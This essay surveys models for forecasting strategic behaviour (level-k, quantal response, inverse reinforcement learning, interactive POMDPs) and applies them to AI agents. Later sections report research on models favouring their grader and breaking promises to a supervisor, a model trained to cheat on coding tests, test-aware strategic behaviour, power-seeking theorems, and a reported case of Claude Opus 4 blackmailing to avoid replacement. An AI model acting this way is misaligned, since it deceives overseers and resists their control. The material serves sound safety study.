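The *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed in 2004, makes the players' beliefs more realistic. Each player best-responds to a mix of all lower levels in their true proportions. The usual version assumes levels follow a Poisson distribution, so the average level is enough to describe the whole population. If the average is 1.5, a level-2 player thinks 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She expects an average guess of 40 and guesses 27, while the level-k model predicts she would guess 22.

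These models also avoid some of the problems caused by multiple equilibria. In the stag hunt, a level-1 player expects its opponent to act at random and so picks the risk-dominant action, and higher-level players choose the same action. This doesn't require the players to agree on a rule for selecting an equilibrium, but the forecaster needs the right assumption about level-0 behavior.

### Errors that depend on their cost

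In the claims game, suppose the other player claims 300 cents. Claiming 300 as well pays 300 cents, and claiming 299 pays 299 plus the transfer. Failing to undercut therefore costs 4 cents when the transfer is 5, and 179 cents when it is 180. Unsurprisingly, people make this mistake more often when the transfer is 5.

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built this into an equilibrium concept in 1995. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better actions more often but make errors, and all of them allow for those errors. The usual version is the *logit* form. If *u*(*a*) is a player's expected payoff from action *a*, the player chooses *a* with probability

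*P*(*a*) = e<sup>λ*u*(*a*)</sup> / Σ<sub>*b*</sub> e<sup>λ*u*(*b*)</sup>

where the sum runs over all the player's actions *b*. The number λ is the *precision*. At λ = 0 the player chooses completely at random, and as λ grows the player gets closer to always best-responding. In an equilibrium, each player's probabilities satisfy this formula when the expected payoffs come from the other players' actual, error-prone probabilities.

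Take the uneven pennies game again, with A's prize of 4 for matching on heads and every other prize 1. Let A play heads with probability *p* and B with probability *q*. Heads is worth 4*q* to A and tails is worth 1 − *q*, a difference of 5*q* − 1. Heads is worth 1 − *p* to B and tails is worth *p*, a difference of 1 − 2*p*. With two actions the logit formula depends only on these differences, so

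*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−λ(5*q* − 1)</sup>) and *q* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−λ(1 − 2*p*)</sup>).

At λ = 1, the solution is *p* ≈ 0.72 and *q* ≈ 0.39. With these values, A's difference is 5 × 0.39 − 1 = 0.95, and the formula gives back *p* ≈ 0.72. B's difference is 1 − 2 × 0.72 = −0.44, and the formula gives back *q* ≈ 0.39.

| Precision λ | A plays heads | B plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
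| 1 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| no errors (Nash) | 0.50 | 0.20 |

When the agents make errors, A's larger prize does affect A's own play. B doesn't avoid heads as thoroughly as it should, so heads is the better action for A. This effect disappears at both ends of the table, so a forecaster can't find A's behaviour by adding a little noise to the Nash answer.

Goeree and Holt ran a game of this kind with 25 people in each role. When the prizes were even, 48% of row players chose Top (the counterpart of A's heads) and 48% of column players chose Left (B's heads). The researchers then raised the row player's prize for matching on Top from 80 cents to $3.20. In the Nash equilibrium, Top stays at 50% and Left falls to 12.5%. In the experiment, 96% of row players chose Top and 16% of column players chose Left. When the prize was only 44 cents, 8% of row players chose Top, while the Nash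 prediction was still 50%.

The logit model correctly predicts that row players' choices follow their own prize, and that column players respond to that prize but stop short of the Nash frequency. It predicts the size of these effects less accurately. If both roles share the same precision, λ, and care only about the money, no value of λ raises Top above about 85% in the $3.20 game, where 24 of 25 row players (96%) chose it. The gap may be due to chance in such a small sample. Level-k reasoning also fits these results. A level-1 row player expects Left half the time and goes for the large prize, and a level-2 column player anticipates this and chooses Right.

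### Predicting games that the model has not seen

A model with adjustable parameters can fit old data well and still forecast badly. In *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore fitted each model on some games and scored it on others. A model's score was the probability it had assigned to the choices people made. They pooled data from ten earlier studies, covering 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games.

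In 82% of the games, every Nash equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that at least one person took, so Nash equilibrium could not be scored without modification. Wright and Leyton-Brown therefore assumed that players sometimes choose at random. In the best fit, players chose at random well over half the time. Even with this change, Nash equilibrium predicted worse than every behavioural model on most of the datasets.

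Level-k and cognitive hierarchy did better than quantal response equilibrium on some datasets and worse on others. The best published model, from 1994, combines limited steps of reasoning with logit errors. On the pooled data, it assigned the test choices a probability about 10<sup>109</sup> times as high as random guessing did. Wright and Leyton-Brown found a simpler combination, with only two adjustable parameters, that reached about 10<sup>110</sup>. These ratios are large because they multiply the gains over many choices. For a single choice, the gain over random guessing is at most about 20%.

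In the fitted 1994 model, 32% of people were at level 0, 42% at level 1 and 26% at level 2, although many researchers assume that level-0 players exist only in other players' beliefs. Camerer and his co-authors had suggested an average level of 1.5 for the cognitive hierarchy model, but the estimate from the pooled data was about half that.

With so many people at level 0, the level-0 rule matters a lot, because it also determines what every higher level responds to. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) make this point about the whole family of models in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*. Later work improved predictions by replacing random choice with rules of thumb, such as picking the action with the best possible outcome, the best worst case or the fairest split. In *ElementaryNet*, d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025) had a neural network learn the level-0 rule,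 with a design that provably prevents it from reasoning about the other player. On its own, this network predicted people much worse than one without the restriction. Once d'Eon and colleagues added higher levels that respond to it, the two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy. Predicting these choices therefore seems to require some strategic reasoning, which a few explicit levels can supply.

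In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 games with two actions for each player. They trained a neural network to predict the choices directly from the payoffs, then measured how much of the network's improvement over random guessing each theory matched. Nash equilibrium matched 22% of the improvement, while a level-1 model with logit errors and risk aversion matched 82%.

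Even the 22% overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts, because it measures only how well the predictions track the differences between games. By average squared error, which Zhu and colleagues tabulate in the 2024 preprint, Nash equilibrium did worse than predicting fifty-fifty in every game. Its error was 0.1625, compared with 0.0875 for fifty-fifty and 0.0073 for the network. An equilibrium often puts all its weight on one action, which produces large errors when a third of people do something else.

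The theories fell short of the network mainly because they used the same precision for every game. When Zhu and colleagues used a network to set the precision, the levels and the players' beliefs about each other's errors separately for each game, the model reached 97%. People made more errors when the payoffs were unequal between the players or when finding the equilibrium took more steps, and fewer when one equilibrium gave both players their highest possible payoff. The result held for 1,008 new people and 500 new games. However, the study left out games with no equilibrium in definite actions, such as matching pennies.

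### Language models as predictors of people

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people behave, so a forecaster might ask one what people will do. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, combined this approach with level-k theory. They gave copies of GPT-4o written instructions to reason to different depths, and chose the mixture of copies that best matched fewer than 200 human answers to one game. In that game, each player asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. Manning and Horton then generated 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them.

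In the average game, the instructed copies gave the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions, 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model did. The cognitive hierarchy formula therefore did no better on these games than Nash equilibrium, which it was meant to improve on. The same theory worked better as instructions to a language model, perhaps because the model could adapt it to details of each game that the formula ignores.

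How well a language model predicts people's decisions also depends on the kind of model. A *base* model has learned only to continue text, while an *aligned* model has had further training to give answers that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of openly available models, each a base model and its aligned version, on predicting 10,050 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The base model predicted better in 213 comparisons and the aligned model in 22.

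On the one-shot games of Zhu and colleagues, the aligned model won 57 comparisons to 14. Aligned models also led in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, but fell behind from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment pushes a model's predictions towards how people ought to play, which helps in simple one-shot games but makes predictions worse once people start to retaliate, bluff and return favours. In the one-shot games, people's choices were fairly well correlated with Nash equilibrium, and the aligned models' predictions were closer to it. The aligned models' advantage there could also arise because textbook one-shot games are common in the training data, as Shapira and colleagues mention. Either way, an ordinary chatbot is probably the wrong version of the model for forecasting a long negotiation between people.

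### Forecasts of real conflicts

All of this evidence comes from games whose payoffs were set by the experimenters, but someone forecasting a real conflict has to define the game first.

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Kesten Green, 2002) compares forecasts made by game theorists, by unaided judgement and by role-play. Green described six real conflicts in disguised form, including a nurses' pay dispute and an occupation of a museum by artists, and asked participants which of several decisions the parties would reach. Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts, and 37% were right. Other participants, using unaided judgement, were right 28% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Green also had people, mostly students, act out the conflicts, and the outcomes matched the real decisions 64% of the time.

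Critics objected that Green had tested game theorists rather than game theory, and that his conflicts might not have suited their methods. He answered the first objection in his reply, *Embroiled in a conflict: who do you call?*, by pointing out that somebody in a conflict who wants a forecast has to get it from someone. He answered the second with a further study in 2005, which added three conflicts of kinds that game theory experts preferred: a hostile takeover bid, a military standoff between neighbouring countries and an employment dispute. The role-players were again more accurate than the game theorists.

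The first objection is still partly valid. If the game theorists did badly because they misjudged the payoffs, the results are evidence against modeling a conflict as a game from a short description, but they don't show how well the theory would do with the right game. However, a forecaster usually has only a description to work from. Role-players don't have to quantify anything, and they respond to what the other side actually does.

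Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist, has made much stronger claims for game theory. His model takes an expert's estimates of where each stakeholder in a decision stands, how much influence it has and how much it cares. It then simulates rounds of bargaining. He has long cited an accuracy of about 90%, a figure he attributes to a CIA evaluation.

In 1995, Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, described the agency's experience with the model. Its forecasts were very accurate, but so were those that analysts made in the traditional way. The model did better on detail, predicting the exact outcome about twice as often. A 90% accuracy rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing how accurate the alternative was. Outsiders can't check most of the forecasts, because they were secret or belonged to private clients. It also isn't clear how close a forecast had to be to count as correct.

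It is also unclear how much the game theory contributes, since the experts' estimates already contain a lot of information. When political scientists compared several models on European Union decisions in the 2000s, an average of the parties' positions, weighted by their influence and interest, predicted outcomes better than Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model. This suggests that much of the accuracy of his forecasts may come from asking well-informed people the right questions.

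### What carries over to AI agents

The general form of these models should apply to AI agents too. An agent with limited computing power may stop after a few steps of reasoning, and it may well make mistakes that reduce its payoff slightly more often than mistakes that reduce it a lot. But researchers fitted the precision, the shares of each level and the level-0 rule to people, so these may not hold for AI agents. Even for people, the precision changes from game to game.

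Language models can resemble people in their choices without making the same kind of error. *Do Language Models Mix?* repeats Goeree and Holt's uneven game with six models that reason before answering. With the largest prize, the models chose Top as the row player in 95% to 99.7% of their replies, compared with 96% for people. In the even game they chose Top about half the time, which also resembles human play. They did so because they almost always picked the action the prompt listed first, and the experiment listed each action first equally often. A logit model would have predicted the average correctly, but anyone who had seen the prompt could have predicted nearly every choice.

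The language models also departed from the logit formula when the stakes changed. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect in the formula as multiplying λ by ten, so higher stakes should bring play closer to the Nash equilibrium. Raising the prizes from $10 to $100 and then $1,000 did not consistently do so, though the dollars were hypothetical. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) applies the other family of models, level-k, to AI by treating language models as players whose level stays fixed from round to round.

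If nobody has measured an agent's errors, a forecaster can solve the game at a range of precisions, as in the table above, and rely on the conclusions that hold across the range. In the pennies game, for example, A plays heads at least half the time and B at most half the time at every precision. If the agent already exists, Green's results suggest the more direct method of putting the agent itself in the role and observing what it does.

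## What if the agent's goals are not known?

The forecasts so far have started from given payoffs. As Hadfield and Koh argue, nobody can be sure what an AI agent's payoffs are, but there may be plenty of behaviour to observe. A forecaster can then try to work out which payoffs would make that behaviour rational and use them to predict what the agent will do next.

### One agent

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the single-agent version of this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, whereas in *inverse reinforcement learning* an observer sees the behaviour and looks for a reward that that behaviour maximises.

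Usually, far too many different rewards fit the agent's behaviour to tell which ones it has. If every outcome has a reward of zero, every action is a best response, so all-zero rewards fit any behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and neither does adding a bonus that the agent always has to give back. Suppose a delivery robot gains 10 points whenever it enters a building, and loses 10 when it leaves or when the job ends. Going through the building is no more attractive than before, so an observer can't tell whether the robot has this bonus. Researchers call adding this kind of bonus *potential shaping*.

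Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This picks out one reward, but gives no particular reason to think it is the true one.

An agent's goals can be easier to infer when it makes mistakes. Suppose a robot always takes the fastest of three routes. An observer learns which route it likes best, but not which it would take if that one closed. If it instead takes the three routes 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, the observer can tell how it ranks all three. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the agent's errors follow the logit form, its behaviour reveals how it ranks every possible policy, whereas the behaviour of a perfect optimiser usually reveals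 only which policies are best. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for games where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The second player's payoffs are easier to learn when it makes logit errors.

The ranking is reliable only in the environment where the observer saw the agent, and forecasts are often about a different one. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes one remedy, which is to watch the agent in several environments, for example by asking a driver to cross different kinds of terrain. For agents whose errors have a known form, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two suitably different environments are typically enough to determine the reward, up to a constant added to every payoff.

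### Several agents

*Inverse game theory* is used to infer players' goals from their behavior when they respond to each other. Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016), in *Inverse Game Theory*, show that a computer can efficiently find payoffs consistent with an observed equilibrium if the analyst knows the game's structure and the payoffs can be described with a few parameters. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026), for instance, treats each payoff as a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, so only the weights need to be estimated. If the analyst must also infer the structure, such as which players affect which, the problem is computationally hard in general.

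Payoffs that fit the observed behavior may still be far from the true ones. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with a stag hunt in which both players always hunt stag, the cooperative action. If this is an equilibrium, the observation implies only that neither player would gain by being the only one to hunt hare. In Clifton's version of the game, a player whose partner switches to hare should switch too. But the following game fits the observation equally well, and in it stag is dominant, so the player should keep hunting stag.

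| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |

A forecaster who has only seen two agents cooperate can't tell whether either would stop if the other did. Freihaut and Ramponi solve this by modelling players who always randomise to some extent. Every action then occurs sometimes, which gives the observer information about the rest of the payoff table, and the game has only one equilibrium.

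### Errors that look like preferences

An analyst can infer the goals of error-prone players only if she allows for their errors. In the uneven pennies game from the last section, A's prize for matching on heads is 4 and every other prize is 1. At a precision of 1, A plays heads 72% of the time and B plays heads 39%.

Suppose an analyst sees these frequencies and assumes Nash equilibrium. A must then be indifferent between heads and tails. If A's prize is 1 for matching on tails and *x* for matching on heads, then 0.39*x* = 0.61, so *x* ≈ 1.6. The analyst concludes that A values matching on heads about 1.6 times as much as matching on tails, when the true ratio is 4 to 1. B must be indifferent too, so the analyst uses the same method and concludes that B values winning with heads 2.6 times as much as winning with tails, when B actually values them equally.

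The analyst can't detect the mistake from the data, because the wrong payoffs reproduce both frequencies exactly. The mistake only matters when something changes. Suppose someone offers A a bonus of 1 for every match on heads. The analyst expects A to stay at 72% and B to fall to 28%, but with the true payoffs and errors, A rises to 77% and B falls only to 37%.

A method that tolerates noisy data would not necessarily help. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) presents a method that chooses the payoffs that minimise the total players could have gained if each had changed only their own behaviour. In simulated competition between firms, it stayed accurate with noisy observations that made older methods fail. But in the pennies game, the analyst's wrong payoffs already bring that total to zero, so the method could still choose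 them.

Allowing for errors is better, but it adds an unknown. Under the logit formula, the natural logarithm of A's odds of playing heads (0.72/0.28) equals its precision λ times the difference in expected payoff between heads and tails:

0.94 = λ(0.39*x* − 0.61)

Many combinations of λ and *x* satisfy this equation. The table gives four and what each implies about the bonus. B keeps its true prizes and precision throughout.

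| Assumed precision of A | Prize for heads that fits | A plays heads after the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 75% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 77% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 88% |

Every row gives 72% before the bonus. Paying the bonus and watching what happens would distinguish the rows, although telling 77% from 80% reliably could take many hundreds of rounds. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) generalizes this idea into a method for an outsider to learn the players' payoffs by sending them signals and making payments that depend on how they play. The method assumes that the players learn from experience well enough that, in the long run, no single fixed action would have done noticeably better, but it doesn't assume that they are in equilibrium.

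### Goals or mistakes?

The bonus separates the rows only because the analyst has assumed that errors follow the logit formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider what can be inferred from behaviour without such an assumption. They divide an agent into a goal and a decision procedure, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. For any goal an observer proposes, some decision procedure would turn it into the observed behaviour. One such procedure ignores the goal and does what the agent does. More data doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

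An obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the goal and the procedure, and they find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing, and just happens to behave this way.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does, and succeeds perfectly.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does, and fails perfectly.

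Each of these takes only a few more lines of code than a description of the behaviour. A realistic explanation has to include much more, such as how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is therefore longer, though they don't prove this part.

We can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite, either. In the pennies game, suppose A loses 4 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, and has a precision of −1, so it tends to choose the worse action. This A plays exactly as the original A does.

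This matters less for forecasting than for AI that infers what people want in order to help them, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's concern. A system that mistakes someone's errors for goals may help them make more errors. A forecaster who only needs to know what an agent will do in familiar situations can use any explanation that fits its past behaviour. But if a developer releases a new version with the same goals and fewer errors, the forecaster needs to know which parts of the old behaviour were errors.

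People routinely judge each other's goals and often agree, so they must be relying on shared assumptions that didn't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a few would be enough to infer the rest. Skalse and Abate describe two attempts to improve the assumptions. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the agent's decision procedure from data, but had significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model of the procedure can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that these errors shrink as the model becomes more accurate. This experimental finding is encouraging for a forecaster with a roughly correct model, but it isn't a guarantee.

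With AI agents, forecasters can also use the agent's instructions and training as evidence, and may be able to change what a copy of it believes. They still have to make assumptions about how this evidence relates to the agent's goals.

### The user, the developer or the grader?

When a language model does a job for someone, its payoffs could depend on at least three things: what the user wants, what the developer wants, or what is rewarded by its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs in training. These usually coincide, because developers generally want satisfied users and design graders accordingly, so we can't tell from ordinary good behaviour which one the model is pursuing.

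*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes between candidate goals by changing what models believe. The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then compared how often each copy used each style on coding tasks. The documents need to give the grader and users conflicting preferences because, in early trials that gave only one party's preference, models sometimes inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

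The researchers applied this to four saved stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the grader was in conflict with users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. The model's choices in conflicts between two of the others changed comparatively little.

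*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* also reports the detailed results of honesty tests. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish the job.

| What the documents said | Early stage broke its promise | Late stage broke its promise |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | 40% | 87% |
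| Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the job finished | 24% | 9% |

A forecaster who gave the late-stage model its developer's payoffs would have got both cases backwards.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. The method identified the right party each time on short programming tasks, but on three other sets of tasks the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, so it doesn't establish how released models behave, or how any model behaves on long projects.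 It does suggest that forecasters should seriously consider that an agent may act on the grader's payoffs, especially when its task resembles its training.

Even a clear result leaves part of the goal unknown. A model might seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or because approval protects some other goal, for instance by making further training less likely to change it. The two kinds of model can behave identically until graders lose all influence over them. Tests also reveal less about an agent that can tell it is being tested, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

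### Does the model have consistent preferences at all?

Payoffs can only describe an agent whose choices are reasonably consistent. If its preferences form a cycle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no set of payoffs fits them. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then fitted a single set of payoffs to each model's answers. More capable models had fewer cycles, and the payoffs fitted their choices better.

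Other tests have been less favourable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) studied the cultural values that language models express in surveys. The answers changed with the question's format, and a model's answers on some topics were poor predictors of its answers on others.

The two findings are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues combined answers from different presentations of each choice. Averages can be consistent even when individual answers are not. The models that almost always picked the first-listed action in the even pennies game, for example, look indifferent on average. Payoffs fitted to averages may therefore help forecast how often a model does something across many prompts, but be of little use for forecasting its response to a single prompt. Choices between described outcomes are also only indirect evidence of what a model will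 do when it can act.

### Forecasts that need no exact goal

Some forecasts may not require knowing the agent's goal. An agent whose goal is to deliver parcels and one whose goal is to prove theorems will both achieve less if someone switches them off. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

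An agent needs more than a goal to resist being switched off. According to *Advanced agent properties* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, an agent would resist if it chose actions by their expected consequences across many domains, and knew that it was a computer with an off-switch and that being off would make its goals less likely to be achieved. A chess program looks ahead very well but doesn't know it has an off-switch.

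Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a formal version of part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different payoffs to these four outcomes. In 18 of them, the highest payoff goes to one of the three outcomes available by staying on, so staying on is optimal for three-quarters of the assignments. The theorems extend this counting to agents that move through many states. Under certain symmetry conditions, an action that keeps more options open than another is optimal for at least half of the ways to rearrange any given set of payoffs.

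Counting the possible goals doesn't show how likely an agent is to have each one. A developer who trains an agent to accept shutdown is trying to produce one of the six assignments that favour accepting it, and might succeed. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by considering only goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, because many goals that match in the training situations differ in the new one. How far this result applies to a real system depends on whether its training included situations like the new one.

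The count also depends on which outcomes the goals can distinguish. If the agent can care about what people do after shutting it down, and they could do three different things, then three outcomes follow each choice and neither choice has an advantage.

Another objection is that trained systems may not maximise anything. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can consistently take actions that earn high reward without representing reward. If it has learned a collection of habits, theorems about optimal policies don't apply to it directly, and its behaviour in a new situation depends on which habits the situation triggers.

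There is some evidence that trained models behave as predicted. Kovařík and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time in a test where it believed that another model was about to replace it. Instrumental convergence could explain this result, but so could training on many stories in which threatened characters resort to blackmail. The two explanations lead to different forecasts when the agent could avoid replacement in a way that no story describes.

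## How can an agent that plans ahead be modelled?

A *planner* is an agent that compares sequences of future actions and takes the first step of the best one. An agent that resists shutdown because of what it would then fail to achieve is one example. To forecast what a planner will do, a forecaster has to know its payoffs and model how actions change the world, what the planner can see and what it expects other agents to do. The simplest model assumes that there are no other agents and that the planner sees everything.

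### One planner with nothing hidden

A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent aims to maximise its expected total reward, with each reward usually multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

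Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two roads each day. The fast road earns it 10, but one time in five the robot breaks down there and never works again. The slow road earns 7 and is safe. To compare them, the planner needs the *value* of each state, which is the most it can expect to earn from that state onwards:

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*) ]

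Here *R* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *T* is the probability that *s′* comes next. Values appear on both sides because today's value depends on tomorrow's. *Value iteration* solves the equation by starting with values of zero, putting them into the right-hand side, using the results as the new values, and repeating. Each repetition adds a day of looking ahead. With γ = 0.9, a working robot gets these values:

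| Days the robot looks ahead | Fast road today | Slow road today |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 17.2 | 16 |
| 3 | 22.4 | 22.5 |
| no limit | 60.4 | 70 |

A robot that looks one or two days ahead takes the fast road, and one that looks further takes the slow road, although both have the same goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the fast road is better even for a robot that looks ahead without limit. A forecaster who knows a planner's goal exactly can therefore still predict the wrong action.

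### Hidden information

A planner often can't see which state it is in. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, models this by adding observations whose probabilities depend on the state. The planner chooses actions based on its *belief*, a probability for each possible state, which it revises after every observation.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) uses the standard example of an agent facing two doors. Opening one door reveals a prize, for a payoff of 10, and opening the other reveals a tiger, for a payoff of −100. Each turn, the agent can open a door or listen. Listening has a payoff of −1, and the agent hears the tiger's growl from the correct side 85% of the time.

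At first, opening either door is worth −45 on average. After one growl from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 85%, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. After two growls from the left, the probability is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 97%, and opening the right-hand door is worth about 6.7. With three turns and no discounting, the best plan is to listen twice, then open the opposite door if both growls came from the same side and listen again if they didn't. This plan earns 2.7 on average. The agent listens for at least two of its three turns, even though its payoffs include no reward for information.

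### Planners that model each other

Now suppose a second agent faces the same doors, and whenever either agent opens one, the tiger moves to a random side. When the other agent opens a door, the growls the planner has already heard stop being useful, and the planner gets no warning. The planner could treat the other agent as noise, for example by assuming it has a 10% chance of opening each door on each turn. But this assumption never changes, so the planner can't learn how the other agent behaves, however long they interact.

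Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's *interactive POMDP* instead includes the other agent in the state. The planner has beliefs about where the tiger is and about which of several models describes the other agent. Some models are simple, such as one that picks actions at random. Others give the agent beliefs and payoffs and assume that it chooses rationally. After each turn, the planner works out what each model would have done and compares this with what it heard, since a door that opens usually creaks. It also estimates what the other agent heard and now believes. If it thinks the other agent has heard two growls from the left, it can expect that agent to open the right-hand door next.

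The other agent may be modelling the planner too, so the planner needs beliefs about the other's beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on. In general, no computer can calculate with an endless series of beliefs. An agent that planned perfectly against every opponent would also have to model opponents that were modelling it, which leads to the same kind of self-reference that makes some mathematical questions undecidable. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore stop the series at a finite level. A level-0 planner treats others as noise, a level-1 planner models others as level 0 or simpler, and a level-2 planner models others as level 1 or lower. This resembles the level-k model, except that these planners revise their beliefs about the other agent as they watch it.

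With the cut-off, value iteration works as it does for a single planner, and each repetition shrinks the error to at most γ times what it was. Planning still takes a lot of computation, because a planner that considers *M* models at each level has to solve roughly *M*<sup>*l*</sup> ordinary POMDPs to plan at level *l*, which is 1,000 for ten models and three levels. A planner at any finite level may also fail to predict another that reasons more deeply.

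The number of possible plans is also a problem. The two-agent tiger game has three actions and six possible observations per turn, which gives 2,187 complete plans for two turns and more than 10<sup>20</sup> for three. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) replaces the full set of nested beliefs with a random sample, which makes the beliefs manageable but doesn't reduce the number of plans. Another method does reduce the number of plans, but *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) notes that that method's beliefs grow exponentially with how far ahead the other agent looks.

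### AIXI, the ideal planner

These planners all start out knowing the rules of their environment. Hutter removes this assumption in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. His agent, now known as AIXI, considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across this mixture, and gradually shifts the weight towards environments that predict its observations well. In a game like chess, AIXI would have to learn the rules as it played.

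AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it. Hutter also describes a version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps per turn. Its running time per turn is proportional to *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>, so allowing programs of up to 100 bits multiplies *t* by more than 10<sup>30</sup>. AIXI is mainly useful to a forecaster as a precise definition of unlimited planning. Even as an ideal, it handles other agents like itself poorly, because it considers only computable environments and a world containing another AIXI is not computable.

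### The centipede game

Planning against another planner can be studied in a much smaller setting. In the *centipede game*, players A and B take turns to either take the larger share of a growing sum of money, which ends the game, or pass. McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, ran the first experiment. The payoffs in the four-move version were, in dollars:

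| The game ends when | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A takes at move 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| B takes at move 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A takes at move 3 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| B takes at move 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| nobody takes | 6.40 | 1.60 |

At move 4, B gets $3.20 by taking and $1.60 by passing, so B takes. A expects this at move 3 and prefers $1.60 to $0.80, so A takes. B therefore takes at move 2, preferring $0.80 to $0.40, and A takes at move 1, preferring $0.40 to $0.20. Under backward induction, the game ends at move 1 and the players share $0.50, when they could have shared $8 if both had always passed.

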